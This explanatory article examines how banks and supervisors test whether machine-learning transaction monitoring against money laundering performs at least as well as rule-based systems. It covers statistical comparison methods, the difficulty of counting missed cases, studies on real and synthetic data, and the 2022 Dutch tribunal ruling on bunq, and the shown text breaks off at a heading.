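# How regulators decide a learned system is as safe as the rules it replaces

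## Transaction monitoring and the claim that a learned system is as good as rules

Transaction monitoring is a bank's continuing check of its customers' payments for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing. Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. United Nations officials estimate that it amounts to 2.1 to 4 per cent of the world economy, a figure cited in *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022). Most countries legally require banks to look for it. In the European Union, banks must continuously watch their business relationships for unusual or suspicious transactions, according to the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA)'s *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026).

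Most banks monitor transactions with a rule-based system, which raises an alert when a payment meets conditions that people wrote, such as an amount above a threshold. An alert flags a payment or customer for an analyst to review. In a learned system, a model fitted to data by machine learning produces the alerts or risk scores. Rules are still the main technique in use according to *BlazingAML* (2026), and *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) calls their replacement by machine learning more an aspiration than a reality. A bank that wants to switch has to satisfy its supervisor, the public authority that checks whether banks comply, and would naturally claim that the new system works at least as well as the old one. The meaning of that claim depends on how monitoring works and on how much a bank can know about the payments its system let through.

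### From a payment to a report

When a customer pays $3,000 in cash into an account at an American bank, the deposit starts as a record in the bank's core system. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, describes what usually happens next in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). The bank extracts the fields that monitoring needs (names, account numbers, amount, date, type of transaction, the countries involved), converts them to a common format, loads them into a data warehouse, checks their quality and passes them on to the monitoring system. But a few Hong Kong banks had failed to account for critical data while changing their core systems. This mistake can leave long gaps in monitoring, because neither rules nor a learned model can catch a payment that never reaches the monitoring system.

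Suppose the deposit does arrive and is checked against a rule. We can build a realistic rule from the chapter *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* in the examiners' manual published by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of the US bank regulators. BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. The rule covers one segment, or group of customers: retail customers who receive direct deposits such as wages. It raises an alert when a customer's small cash deposits reach $30,000 within 15 days. Our customer's first nine deposits of $3,000 stay below that threshold, and the tenth raises an alert.

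The rule is designed this way because American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who want to avoid that report split their cash into smaller sums, which is called structuring. The manual warns against a filter that flags only more than $10,000 of cash in a day, because it would miss the people who are structuring. But customers can stay just below any threshold. Someone who makes ten deposits of $2,900 reaches only $29,000 and doesn't trigger the rule. Banks choose their own thresholds. Some banks in the HKMA report set them a certain number of standard deviations above the average of past transactions, or at a percentile, and apply stricter thresholds to high-risk customers.

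The alert goes to an analyst, who looks at the account, the customer's file and outside sources, and writes down a conclusion. A decision-maker or a committee then decides whether to send a suspicious transaction report to the national financial intelligence unit. Americans call it a suspicious activity report, or SAR. Ten cash deposits do not by themselves require a report. As NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains, the bank must file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the cash-reporting rule. The 30 days for filing run from that judgement, not from the alert. After filing, the bank keeps watching the account in case the activity continues.

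A learned system would assess the same deposit without a $30,000 threshold. It might combine how often this customer deposits cash, how that compares with other wage earners, and how quickly the money leaves again into a score between 0 and 1. The bank picks a cutoff, and scores above it become alerts. A supervised model learns from the outcomes of past investigations, while an unsupervised model looks for activity that departs from the usual pattern. The alert might come at the fourth deposit instead of the tenth, and the customer with $29,000 might score high too. But if analysts in past years closed most alerts on wage earners with cash, a supervised model will have learned to score them low and will miss the customer whom the rule caught.

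Comparing a customer's activity with its own past is not always a good guide either. The FFIEC manual gives the example of a cheque-cashing business that deposits large amounts of cash, when such businesses normally withdraw cash to pay their customers. The account may still look regular against its own history.

### False alarms and missed cases

A false positive is an alert on activity that review shows to be harmless. A false negative, or missed case, is suspicious activity on which the system raised no alert. Rule-based systems produce many false positives. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites rates of 95 to 98 per cent of alerts. Reviewing them takes up bank analysts' time every day, so most of the enthusiasm for machine learning is about reducing false positives.

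Precision and recall correspond to the two errors. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of suspicious cases that triggered an alert. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) shows that the two can differ widely. It tested a learned model and a pair of simple rules, one flagging very large amounts and the other flagging transfers between countries, on about 1.43 million transactions from SAML-D, a synthetic data set in which every laundering transaction is labeled. The test included 1,697 laundering transactions.

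| | Simple rules | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | about 150,000 | 72 |
| Laundering transactions caught | 525 | 64 |
| Laundering transactions missed | 1,172 | 1,633 |
| Precision | about 0.35% | 89% |
| Recall | 31% | 4% |

The model is about 250 times better on precision but misses more cases than two crude rules. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the paper set the model's cutoff for high precision, and a lower cutoff would have raised more alerts and caught more laundering. The rules did better than chance, since 150,000 transactions picked at random would have contained about 178 laundering ones. Still, a bank could truthfully report only the precision figures and give readers the wrong idea of how detection had changed.

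Reducing false positives usually means missing more launderers, because honest and criminal activity overlap. Many people deposit cash for good reasons, and many launderers take care to look like them. Wherever the bank sets the threshold, it will flag some honest customers and miss some launderers, and lowering the threshold to catch more launderers will flag more honest customers. A system that has better information, or uses it better, can separate the groups more cleanly and reduce both errors. It is reasonable to hope that learned systems will do this, but a fall in false positives alone isn't evidence that they have, because raising the threshold on the old rules would produce the same fall.

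### Why missed cases stay out of sight

The table above includes missed transactions only because someone created the data and knew which transactions were laundering. A bank cannot review every transaction, so its analysts review those that raised an alert. The bank does not know which of the others were laundering, so it cannot count the ones it missed. *Tide* (2026), which describes a generator of artificial laundering data, notes that methods that flag outliers are also hard to validate without true labels.

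Even the verdicts a bank does have are uncertain, because a report records only a suspicion. American banks have no duty to investigate or confirm the underlying crime, and the FFIEC manual calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". When a bank counts an alert as a true positive, usually an analyst found the activity suspicious enough to pass on, and another analyst might have disagreed. Some reports are also defensive. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, acknowledges this in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025). The statement advises banks to review old reports and separate the good ones from those filed without much confidence that a crime had taken place.

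Knowing what the police did with a report would settle these doubts, but banks seldom find out. The same statement lists feedback from law enforcement as a measure of success, but only "if available". In an earlier statement, the Wolfsberg Group (2024) complained that the growing number of reports was not producing proportionate results against financial crime.

The Wolfsberg Group defines recall over "all known instances of suspicious activity", and in most banks the rules found most of the known instances. Measured on those cases, the rules score close to 100 per cent by construction, and a learned system can at best match them. A supervised model also learns from cases that the rules selected, so it may miss the same kinds of activity that they miss. Other sources can reveal some of the cases that the rules missed. Tellers refer customers whom no system flagged, the police ask about others,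 and in below-threshold sampling a bank reviews activity that fell just short of an alert. Where missed cases are rare, the sample has to be large to be informative.

### Closing alerts, adding alerts, replacing the rules

Banks put learned models to three different uses, and the claim they need to defend is different for each.

The most cautious approach is to keep the rules and have a model sort the alerts they raise. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that runs its transactions through 70 to 100 rule scenarios and has a model score the alerts from some of the simpler ones. In one set-up it tested, the lowest-scoring alerts closed automatically and a dedicated team reviewed them afterwards. A bank in the HKMA report does much the same with sample checks, and tracks the percentage of alerts that the model wrongly discounted. If the model only ranks alerts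 and analysts still review them all, the only loss is a delay in reaching the lowest-ranked ones. If the model closes alerts, it can only add to the cases the rules miss, because it sees nothing that the rules did not flag. These additional misses are easy to look for, since the closed alerts form a finite list that anyone can sample. The claim to test is that this list contains almost nothing an analyst would have reported. AMLA's draft guidelines of June 2026 allow automatic closing only where the automated analysis shows no sign of suspicious or unusual activity, according to the law firm CMS in *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR* (2026).

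A bank can also run a learned model alongside the rules and review the alerts from both, on the claim that the extra alerts are worth the analysts' time. The bank still catches everything the rules caught, as long as the extra work does not crowd out the old. It can show a gain by counting the reports that came from the model alone, without estimating how many cases went unseen. The Wolfsberg Group recommends this kind of combination, with rules for well-defined risks, supervised models where past investigations left clear outcomes, and unsupervised models for patterns nobody has described yet. It also argues that a bank may be right to run an imperfect model if the model finds crime the bank would otherwise have missed. This argument is persuasive for a model that supplements the rules, but it does not carry over to one that replaces them, because the bank then also has to ask what it stopped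 finding.

The full difficulty arises when a learned system replaces the rules. It will miss some cases the rules flagged and flag others they missed, and the bank has to weigh the two groups against each other after seeing only part of each. The Wolfsberg statement acknowledges that a new approach may "not detect everything historically considered suspicious", and argues that better leads for the police make up for this. That may be true, but it is an argument for accepting some losses in return for gains, and a supervisor told that the new system is "at least as good" could easily think it still detects everything the rules did.

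### What an equivalence claim has to specify

An equivalence claim is a claim that a new system is at least as good as the existing one, the baseline, within a stated margin. A bank could claim, for example, that over the twelve months from January, on cash deposits and transfers by retail customers, its learned system will raise an alert on at least 95 per cent of the customers whom analysts report after an alert from the present rules. This claim is narrow and doesn't cover cases that the rules miss, but it is much easier to disprove than a vague claim that the system "works at least as well".

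The claim that a learned system is as good as rules depends on which version of "the present rules" is the baseline. Banks retune their rules, typically every one to two years according to the HKMA report, and a model that beats a neglected set of rules might not beat the same set after a month's work on the thresholds. The Wolfsberg Group doubts that the old system should be the baseline at all. In its view, the old rules flagged activity too indiscriminately and produced many poor reports, and a new system that reproduced their output would reproduce their faults. This argument has some merit, though the banks making it would also be spared the comparison. The group still wants banks to assess the quality of the reports that the old system would have produced and the new one would not. If a bank expects its other controls to catch those cases, the group wants it to confirm that they do.

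The choice of measure can decide the result, as the table showed. Banks commonly track the number of alerts, the false-positive rate and the share of alerts that end in a report, but none of these count the cases a system missed. The result also depends on which customers, products and types of payment the claim covers. A model may be good on retail transfers and useless on trade finance, and an average over the two would hide the difference. The Wolfsberg statement asks banks to be clear about which products the new system leaves out. Banks should also say whether they are comparing the two automated systems or all of their monitoring, including tellers.

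The margin is the part that banks have most reason to leave vague. Statisticians call it a non-inferiority margin, meaning the largest loss of performance, fixed in advance, that still counts as "as good as". In the example it is 5 per cent, so the bank is asking for permission to miss up to one in twenty reported customers. If the bank chose the margin after seeing the results, it could make almost any loss look acceptable. The Wolfsberg Group proposes something similar when it says that a bank must explain and agree how likely the model is to miss suspicious activity, so that the design has a tolerance level, but it does not suggest a figure.

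The result of a comparison also depends on the period it covers. In a parallel run, the old and new systems process the same transactions and the bank compares their alerts. Some Hong Kong banks did this early in deployment. The Wolfsberg statement calls parallel runs "an artefact of a less advanced testing environment" and prefers tests on historical data, which are faster and can cover several years. But launderers change their methods, and a model may do well on past data because it was fitted to that data. A parallel run at least uses transactions made after the model was built. Either way, the result applies only to the months tested, and it does not carry over to a retrained model, which is a new system.

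### Laws that set results and laws that set methods

American law on cash regulates banks both by setting a method and by setting a result. To meet the duty to report cash transactions above $10,000, a bank compares each amount with that threshold, and an examiner can check whether it did so correctly. The bank must also report suspicious activity, but the law lets it decide how to find it. The regulators' enforcement statement in the FFIEC manual describes a "reasonably designed" compliance programme that includes ongoing monitoring to identify and report suspicious transactions. The manual's chapter on suspicious activity tells each bank to work out the filtering criteria that suit it best.

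The European approach is similar. Under AMLA's draft guidelines, as CMS describes them, monitoring may be manual, automated or something in between, provided that the bank can explain it, tests it regularly, documents it and keeps it in proportion to the bank's risks. Owning machine-learning tools does not prove that monitoring works. A bank that materially changes its monitoring logic should follow a documented framework for transition and validation. AMLA published the final guidelines on 2 December 2026. *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) reports that AMLA had considered prescribing which sources firms must consult about their customers but chose principles instead.

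Where the law leaves the method open, a supervisor can still judge a bank's method by asking whether a sensible person would expect it to work. A filter that reacts only to $10,000 a day fails that test even before anyone finds a case it missed. The supervisor can also judge results by looking for suspicious activity that the bank should have reported but did not. This comes closest to serving the law's purpose, but it is expensive because someone has to review activity that raised no alert.

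A regulator can instead judge the process by looking at who chose the thresholds and why, who tested them, and what the analysts wrote down. The FFIEC manual tends to favor this approach. It acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, and tells examiners to concentrate on how the bank reaches its decisions. A bank that followed an established process and decided not to file should not be criticized for it unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. Under the FFIEC examination procedures, the examiner follows an alert through the entire process, which is a good way to find careless analysts but will miss the customer with $29,000, who never triggered an alert.

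None of these duties refers to the old system. A bank required to detect suspicious transactions could prove that its learned system matches rules that detected few of them, and still be in breach. Banks argue from the old rules because nobody can directly measure the result the law requires, whereas the supervisor has often examined those rules and let them run. The strength of the argument depends on what the supervisor examined. If it looked only at the process, it never established how many cases the old rules missed, so matching them does not show how many the learned system misses.

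## Comparing two systems when most missed cases are unseen

A bank can find out which of two systems catches more suspicious customers by running them in parallel, provided that analysts review the alerts of both to the same standard. It does not need to know how many suspicious customers it has. Finding out how many both systems missed would take much more work.

In a hypothetical example, a bank runs its rules and a learned system side by side on 1,000,000 customer-months (one customer's activity in one month). The rules raise 20,000 alerts, which lead to 1,000 suspicious transaction reports. The learned system raises 8,000 alerts, which lead to 1,100 reports. The two systems have 3,000 alerts in common, which lead to 800 of the reports.

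| Alert raised by | Customer-months | Reports | Reviews per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems | 3,000 | 800 | about 4 |
| Rules only | 17,000 | 200 | 85 |
| Learned system only | 5,000 | 300 | about 17 |
| Neither | 975,000 | unknown | unknown |

The bank could truthfully announce that its new system finds 10 per cent more suspicious activity with 60 per cent fewer alerts, which is the form that HSBC's published figures take. The announcement would omit that the new system missed 200 of the 1,000 cases that the rules caught.

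### Why the unseen cases cancel

Let a be the number of cases that both systems found (800), b the number that only the learned system found (300), c the number that only the rules found (200), and d the number that neither found. Nobody knows d. The detection rates, or recall, of the two systems are:

learned system's detection rate = (a + b) / (a + b + c + d)

rules' detection rate = (a + c) / (a + b + c + d)

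Both rates have the same denominator, so it disappears when we divide one by the other:

ratio of detection rates = (a + b) / (a + c) = 1,100 / 1,000 = 1.10

The ratio is 1.10 whether d is 10 or 10,000.

Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to compare screening tests, because they cannot justify an invasive examination of everyone who tests negative. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) explains that a trial verifying only the positives cannot give either test's sensitivity (its detection rate), but can give the ratio of the two. Such a trial can also give the ratio of the false-positive rates. In the example, the learned system raised 6,900 harmless alerts and the rules raised 19,000, so the ratio of false-positive rates is 0.36.

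Van de Ven and colleagues also derive the ratio of sensitivities another way. They divide the share of the old test's cases that the new test also finds by the share of the new test's cases that the old test also finds. Here the learned system found 80 per cent of the rules' cases, and the rules found 73 per cent of the learned system's, so the ratio is again 1.10.

The cancellation works only if a "case" means the same thing for both systems. Analysts who know that an alert came from the learned system may look at it harder or trust it less, and either would change how many cases they count. The bank can prevent this by hiding the source of each alert. It also has to investigate the 5,000 alerts that only the learned system raised, or at least a random sample of them, on top of its normal work.

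Banks can avoid one source of bias that can affect screening trials, because customers cannot withdraw from monitoring and both systems can process every customer. Van de Ven and colleagues developed their method for a cervical screening trial in which women knew which test they would get first. More women withdrew when that test was the more burdensome one. Because women who avoid screening tend to be at higher risk, such withdrawals can bias a comparison between the two groups.

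### Testing the ratio against a margin

Another million customer-months would give somewhat different counts, so the 1.10 needs an interval. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√[(b + c) / ((a + b)(a + c))] = √[500 / (1,100 × 1,000)] = 0.0213

Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of log 1.10 and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.055 to 1.147. Only the cases on which the systems disagree appear in the formula's numerator, which is why a parallel run is so efficient. If the bank had split its customers in half and run one system on each half, the standard error would have been nearly three times as large. The formula treats customer-months as independent. They are not quite independent, because one launderer may appear in several months, so counting each customer once would be safer.

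Suppose the bank fixed a non-inferiority margin of 0.95 before the run. In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that two treatments are equally good and look for evidence of a difference. In a non-inferiority trial, as Schumi and Wittes (2011) describe, they assume that the new treatment is worse by the margin and look for evidence that refutes this. The bank's whole interval must therefore lie above 0.95. Its lower end is 1.055, so the learned system passes. Because the interval also lies above 1, the bank can say that the learned system detects more than the rules.

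The reversal matters most for small trials. A bank that compared its old and new systems on 50 cases would probably find no statistically significant difference, and might present this as proof that they are equally good. The new system would fail a non-inferiority test on the same cases, because the confidence interval for the difference would be too wide to rule out that it is much worse.

A learned system can pass without improving on the rules. With the same 800 cases in common, the learned system would still have passed if it had produced only 988 reports while the rules produced 1,000.

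### The 200 lost cases

Suppose the bank had instead promised that the learned system would flag at least 95 per cent of the reported customers whom the rules caught. The learned system flagged 800 of those 1,000, or 80 per cent, so it would fail. Yet a bank could describe both promises as "within 5 per cent of the rules". The ratio of detection rates allows newly caught cases to make up for lost ones, but this promise does not.

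Whether the exchange was good depends on the 200 lost cases, which the bank can review because it has the files. If most are thin reports, the kind the Wolfsberg Group wants banks to stop filing, the 300 new cases are worth more. But the lost cases may share a feature that makes them more serious than average.

Suppose 50 of the 1,300 reported cases concern terrorist financing. Both systems found 20 of these, the rules alone found 25, and the learned system alone found 5. In total, the rules found 45 and the learned system found 25, a ratio of 0.56 with an interval of 0.40 to 0.77. The ratio for all other cases is 1.13, and the overall ratio is still 1.10. The bank's learned system therefore passes the test even though it missed half of the reported cases of suspected terrorist financing.

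One remedy is to require a pass in each important category, but the gravest categories often have the fewest cases. If each system had caught 45 of the 50, with 40 in common, their detection rates would be identical, but the lower end of the interval would be 0.87 and the learned system would fail. To show non-inferiority at 0.95 with the same degree of overlap, each system would need to have found about 325 such cases, which would take seven times as much data. The formulas also become less reliable when cases are scarce. In simulations by van de Ven and colleagues, with 5,000 people in each group and a disease rate of 1 per cent, a simple statistical test of this type wrongly passed a new medical test whose performance was exactly at the margin up to 7.5 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

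The bank could collect data for longer or accept a wider margin for terrorist financing. It could also keep the old terrorist-financing rules running alongside the new system, which is probably the best choice if those rules raise few alerts.

### Sampling the customers that neither system flagged

Card fraud tends to come to light because the victim complains. Money laundering has no direct victim, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* points out, so it can stay hidden for longer. A bank therefore learns little about d by waiting and has to investigate customers who triggered no alert.

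Our bank draws 3,000 of the 975,000 unalerted customer-months at random, and its analysts find three that they would have reported. Each sampled customer-month represents 325, so the estimate is 3 × 325 = 975 missed cases. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) recommends this design for algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a given disease. Doctors review every patient the algorithm flags and a simple random sample of the rest, and the researchers divide the number of missed cases in the sample by the fraction sampled.

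Three is a very small number to build on. An exact 95 per cent interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and multiplying by 325 gives roughly 200 to 2,850 missed cases. (The usual shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would put the lower end below zero.) The detection rates inherit this uncertainty:

| Cases missed by both | Rules' detection rate | Learned system's detection rate | Ratio |
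|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 73% | 1.10 |
| 975 | 44% | 48% | 1.10 |
| 2,850 | 24% | 27% | 1.10 |

The bank can be confident that its new system detects more suspicious activity than the rules do and still not know whether it detects a quarter of that activity or three-quarters.

A larger sample would narrow the estimate of d, but analysts would have to investigate nearly 90,000 unalerted customer-months to get it within 20 per cent either way. That is more than four times as many as the rules flagged. Even if the 3,000 had contained no suspicious activity, the result would have been compatible with up to about 975 missed cases at the 95 per cent level.

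Analysts' errors can greatly distort the estimate of missed cases, but Tang and colleagues assume that the doctors' review is always correct. If bank analysts wrongly call one harmless customer in 1,000 suspicious, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three "missed cases" even when the systems have missed none, so a second analyst should check every case found this way. Analysts can also overlook real laundering, which makes the estimate too low.

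A bank that doesn't scale up its sample will greatly overestimate the share of cases its systems catch. It would count 1,300 cases found by the two systems and three missed, and conclude that together they catch 99.8 per cent, when the scaled-up figure is 57 per cent. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) shows how large this error was in a study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain. Doctors checked the result with coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries, in 62.5 per cent of the patients who tested positive on a heart scan but in only 6.9 per cent of those who tested negative. The scan's sensitivity appeared to be 74 per cent among the patients they checked, but was 24 per cent after correction.

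### Cheaper ways to estimate the missed cases

Estimating d from the overlap between the systems, as ecologists estimate fish populations by catching, marking and recatching fish, can give a figure that is much too low. If the two systems detected cases independently, the number missed by both would be b × c / a, or 300 × 200 / 800 = 75, but the random sample indicates at least 200. The systems are probably not independent, because both find the blatant cases and miss the subtle ones, especially when the learned system was trained on the results of the rules.

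Screening trials sometimes avoid the problem by using more tests. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* gave women three tests and assumed that those who tested negative on all three had almost no chance of disease, which made it possible to estimate each test's absolute sensitivity. A bank has no good reason to assume the same about customers its systems did not flag.

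A more promising idea is to sample where missed cases are most likely, as U.S. Bank did when it reviewed activity just below its alert thresholds. Tang and colleagues propose starting with a random pilot sample and, if it shows that missed cases cluster at certain risk scores, directing more of the remaining reviews there. In their simulations, this narrowed the intervals when missed cases clustered and made little difference when the risk scores were uninformative. A bank still has to sample some low-scoring customers, because a model gives its lowest scores to the activity it fails to detect.

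A bank also can't assume that missed cases cluster just below its thresholds. In *Searching for Smurfs*, Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) looked for such a cluster in transactions from a large Danish bank. They fitted a smooth curve to the distribution of transaction amounts and checked whether there were more payments than expected just below the bank's confidential thresholds. They found no evidence of this, so launderers there had probably not learned the thresholds. A review of near-threshold activity may therefore find little and miss larger problems elsewhere.

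Non-inferiority trials in medicine show the risk of relying on the ratio alone. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) argues that such a trial gives reliable evidence when the standard treatment has a substantial effect that earlier trials have measured precisely. A new drug that matches such a treatment must also work. The invented bank's rules catch somewhere between 24 and 67 per cent of suspicious activity, so a system that matches them may be good or poor. Most real banks have not measured their rules even this precisely.

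### Labels that the old rules produced

Many banks would rather test a learned system on past data than pay for a parallel run. The labels in that data (reported or not reported) come mostly from the rules' alerts, so the test is biased and can favour either system.

Suppose the invented bank had tested its learned system on the same million customer-months without investigating the new alerts. The 300 cases that only the learned system found would have no reports, so the test would count them as false positives. The system would get credit for 800 of 1,000 cases, a ratio of 0.80, and would fail the 0.95 margin that it passed in the parallel run. Its precision would appear to be 10 per cent when it is almost 14.

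A second model, which the bank has tuned to imitate the rules, might catch 980 of the 1,000 old cases and no new ones. It would score much higher on the historical test, although the first model detects more suspicious activity. A bank that chooses between models on past data will tend to pick the one that better imitates the rules, and any laundering that the rules have always missed will count as harmless for both models.

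*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) gives some idea of how incomplete labels can be. It uses simulated payments, so every criminal payment is known, and imitates the way real investigations confirm only some crimes. Only 14.5 per cent of the criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and variants designed to evade detection receive one about half as often as ordinary laundering. If investigators confirmed 16 per cent of ordinary cases and 8 per cent of evasive ones, a model that caught 100 ordinary cases would get credit for 16. A model that caught 150 evasive cases would get credit for 12, so it would look worse despite catching more. According to the paper, its own ranking of models depends on these biased labels.

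### Experiments on real data

Published experiments mostly test how well a model reproduces decisions an institution has already made. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, by Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), went further by comparing a model with a working rule-based system at DNB, Norway's largest bank. They trained the model on 13,782 transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on 4,967 from the following six months. The test set had 147 transactions the bank had reported, 2,410 that had raised an alert but were not reported, and 2,410 normal transactions drawn at random from those without an alert.

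The bank had reviewed 2,557 of these transactions, or 51.5 per cent, to find the 147 it reported. The model ranked all 4,967 by suspicion. An analyst working down the list would have found 95 per cent of the reported transactions after reviewing 31.5 per cent of the test set, and 80 per cent after reviewing 20.3 per cent. Jullum and colleagues estimate that this would have cut reviews by 36 per cent in the first case and 51 per cent in the second, allowing for the rules also needing fewer reviews to find fewer cases. The 51 per cent cut would have meant missing about 29 of the 147.

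This careful study is good evidence that a model can rank a bank's existing alerts sensibly, but it has two weaknesses as evidence for replacing the rules. All 147 positives came from the bank's own alerts, so b was zero by design and the study could not be used to test whether the model finds anything new. The test set also contained only one normal transaction for every dismissed alert, whereas a typical bank processes millions of transactions a day. Jullum and colleagues expect slightly better results in production, because most of the additional normal transactions would be easy to recognise. But if even one in 1,000 scored above the cutoff, the model would raise thousands of extra alerts a day, which could cancel out the saving.

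They also tested incomplete training data and found that a model trained only on transactions the rules had flagged is poor at assessing the rest. Without the dismissed alerts, the share of transactions that analysts had to review to reach 95 per cent of reports rose from 31.5 to 37.3 per cent. Without the normal transactions, it rose to 45.2 per cent.

Researchers elsewhere could not check these results because DNB's data are confidential. To help with this problem, Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023), in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, released SynthAML, an artificial data set modelled on 20,000 alerts from the Danish bank Spar Nord. They trained six types of model on alerts from 2020 and tested them on alerts from 2021. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random reported alert above a random dismissed one; guessing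 gives 50 per cent. The best model trained on the real alerts reached 75.6 per cent, and the best one trained on the synthetic alerts reached 64.5 per cent when tested on the real ones. They did not tune the models, so a bank could probably do better. SynthAML can help researchers compare ways of sorting alerts, but, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out customers who never raised an alert, so it contains no cases that Spar Nord's monitoring missed.

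More recent work uses better models but has much the same gap. Guéneau, Celisse and Delange (2025), in *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection*, used three-month payment histories from real company accounts in France. They sent accounts above a high cutoff to investigators and cleared those below a low one. Their best model found 23 per cent of the known fraudsters, or about 27 of 116, when they allowed up to 40 per cent of the accounts sent to investigators to be false alarms, and almost none when they allowed 10 per cent.

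The low cutoff looks more impressive because one version of the model cleared 88 per cent of the honest companies, with at most 2 per cent errors among the cleared accounts. But 2 per cent of more than 1,900 cleared accounts is about 39 fraudsters, a third of all those known. If a bank correctly reported a 2 per cent error rate for this system, a supervisor would be badly wrong to conclude that it misses 2 per cent of fraudsters. Guéneau and colleagues also say that their method is far better than rule-based systems, but their results tables include only learned models. Their data count an account as honest if nobody has detected fraud in it yet.

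*Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) studied insurance claims at the Norwegian company Fremtind from 2020 to 2025. The data included 148 claims that the company had refused and reported for suspected laundering, and about 2.5 million that it had never investigated. The best model placed nearly two-thirds of the laundering cases among the 2 to 6 per cent of claims it ranked as most suspicious. This is a strong result with so few examples, but Fremtind investigates only 0.1 per cent of claims, so fully investigating even 2 per cent would be a large increase.

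Goldar and colleagues acknowledge a problem with their labels. The number of investigated claims rose and fell over time, perhaps because of staffing, regulatory pressure or investigators' interests, so a model could learn to recognise busy periods instead of suspicious claims. To reduce this risk, they removed some uninvestigated claims from the quiet periods. They also cite banking research in which experienced professionals judged laundering risk no better than novices when compared with court outcomes. If that is generally true, even a careful parallel run measures only how well a system agrees with analysts who may themselves be wrong.

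Published figures can be very good when a model only sorts the alerts that rules have raised. *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) cites an earlier model that removed more than 33.3 per cent of false positives and kept 98.8 per cent of true positives. At that rate, the invented bank would lose 12 of its 1,000 reports, well inside a 5 per cent margin. Results can be very different when a model works without the rules. In the synthetic test in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, the ratio of detection rates was 0.12.

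Public evidence from banks remains scarce. The "real dataset" in *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026) consists of records of phishing on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, although Tariq works at the Dutch bank ING. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which tests language models as alert reviewers, relies mainly on SynthAML and a simulator because real bank data are rarely public. A supervisor who needs a, b and c for a particular bank will have to get them from that bank.

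## The 2022 Dutch ruling on bunq's customer profiles and monitoring

A court can decide a dispute about a bank's monitoring without knowing how many cases the monitoring caught and missed. In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for economic administrative law, ruled largely in favour of bunq, an online bank in Amsterdam that uses machine learning in its checks against money laundering. Most of the argument was about whether a bank has to ask new customers what they want an account for, though many reports took the ruling as approval of AI monitoring.

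### From the examination to the tribunal

The Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank) checks whether banks comply with the Wwft, the Dutch law against money laundering and terrorist financing. In November 2018 it examined how bunq analysed its own exposure to financial crime, and concluded that bunq was breaking the law. On 18 July 2019 it gave bunq an instruction, a formal order to follow a set course of action until the breaches end. *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), the central bank's decision to fine bunq in a later case, contains the official chronology.

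bunq objected, and the central bank rejected the objection in February 2020. bunq then went to court in Rotterdam, which was unusual. Banks seldom fight their supervisors in court, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, and cases that reach the tribunal are even rarer. On 5 February 2021 the Rotterdam court gave bunq a narrow win. It annulled only the part of the central bank's decision that dealt with validating how bunq had carried out the instruction. Both sides appealed, and the tribunal gave its ruling, ECLI:NL:CBB:2022:707, on 18 October 2022.

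### The regular user profile

The Wwft requires banks to establish the purpose and intended nature of a customer relationship before it begins. Banks usually do this with interviews and questionnaires, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Ruling on use of AI in banking security*. bunq instead gave each new retail customer a "regular user profile". According to Allen & Overy, the profile's limits included an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of at most €10,000. bunq kept checking whether customers still fitted the profile. When one did not, it asked questions and changed the profile if necessary.

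bunq built the profile with data analysis and artificial intelligence, and assumed that the vast majority of its retail customers would behave accordingly. It also considered these customers a low risk for money laundering, as another law firm explains in Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*. Bird & Bird does not say how bunq established the low risk. If bunq relied on its past alerts, it would have had the same problem as a bank that tests a model on old labels.

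The profile may not have been a learned system. bunq derived the limits from data, but a check on whether a customer has made more than 150 payments works like any other rule. However, the published limits are only a sample, and bunq may also have run more sophisticated models.

Suppose a 22-year-old lets a launderer use his account. Each month he receives three payments of €2,900 and forwards the money the same day. He is the right age, makes few payments and never holds more than €10,000, so on the published limits alone he is a regular user. If he had told the bank at the start that he was a student living on €700 a month, the payments would look odd. But he could have claimed to be a freelance designer, which would have made them look normal. Neither method is clearly better at catching him.

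### Whether a bank has to ask

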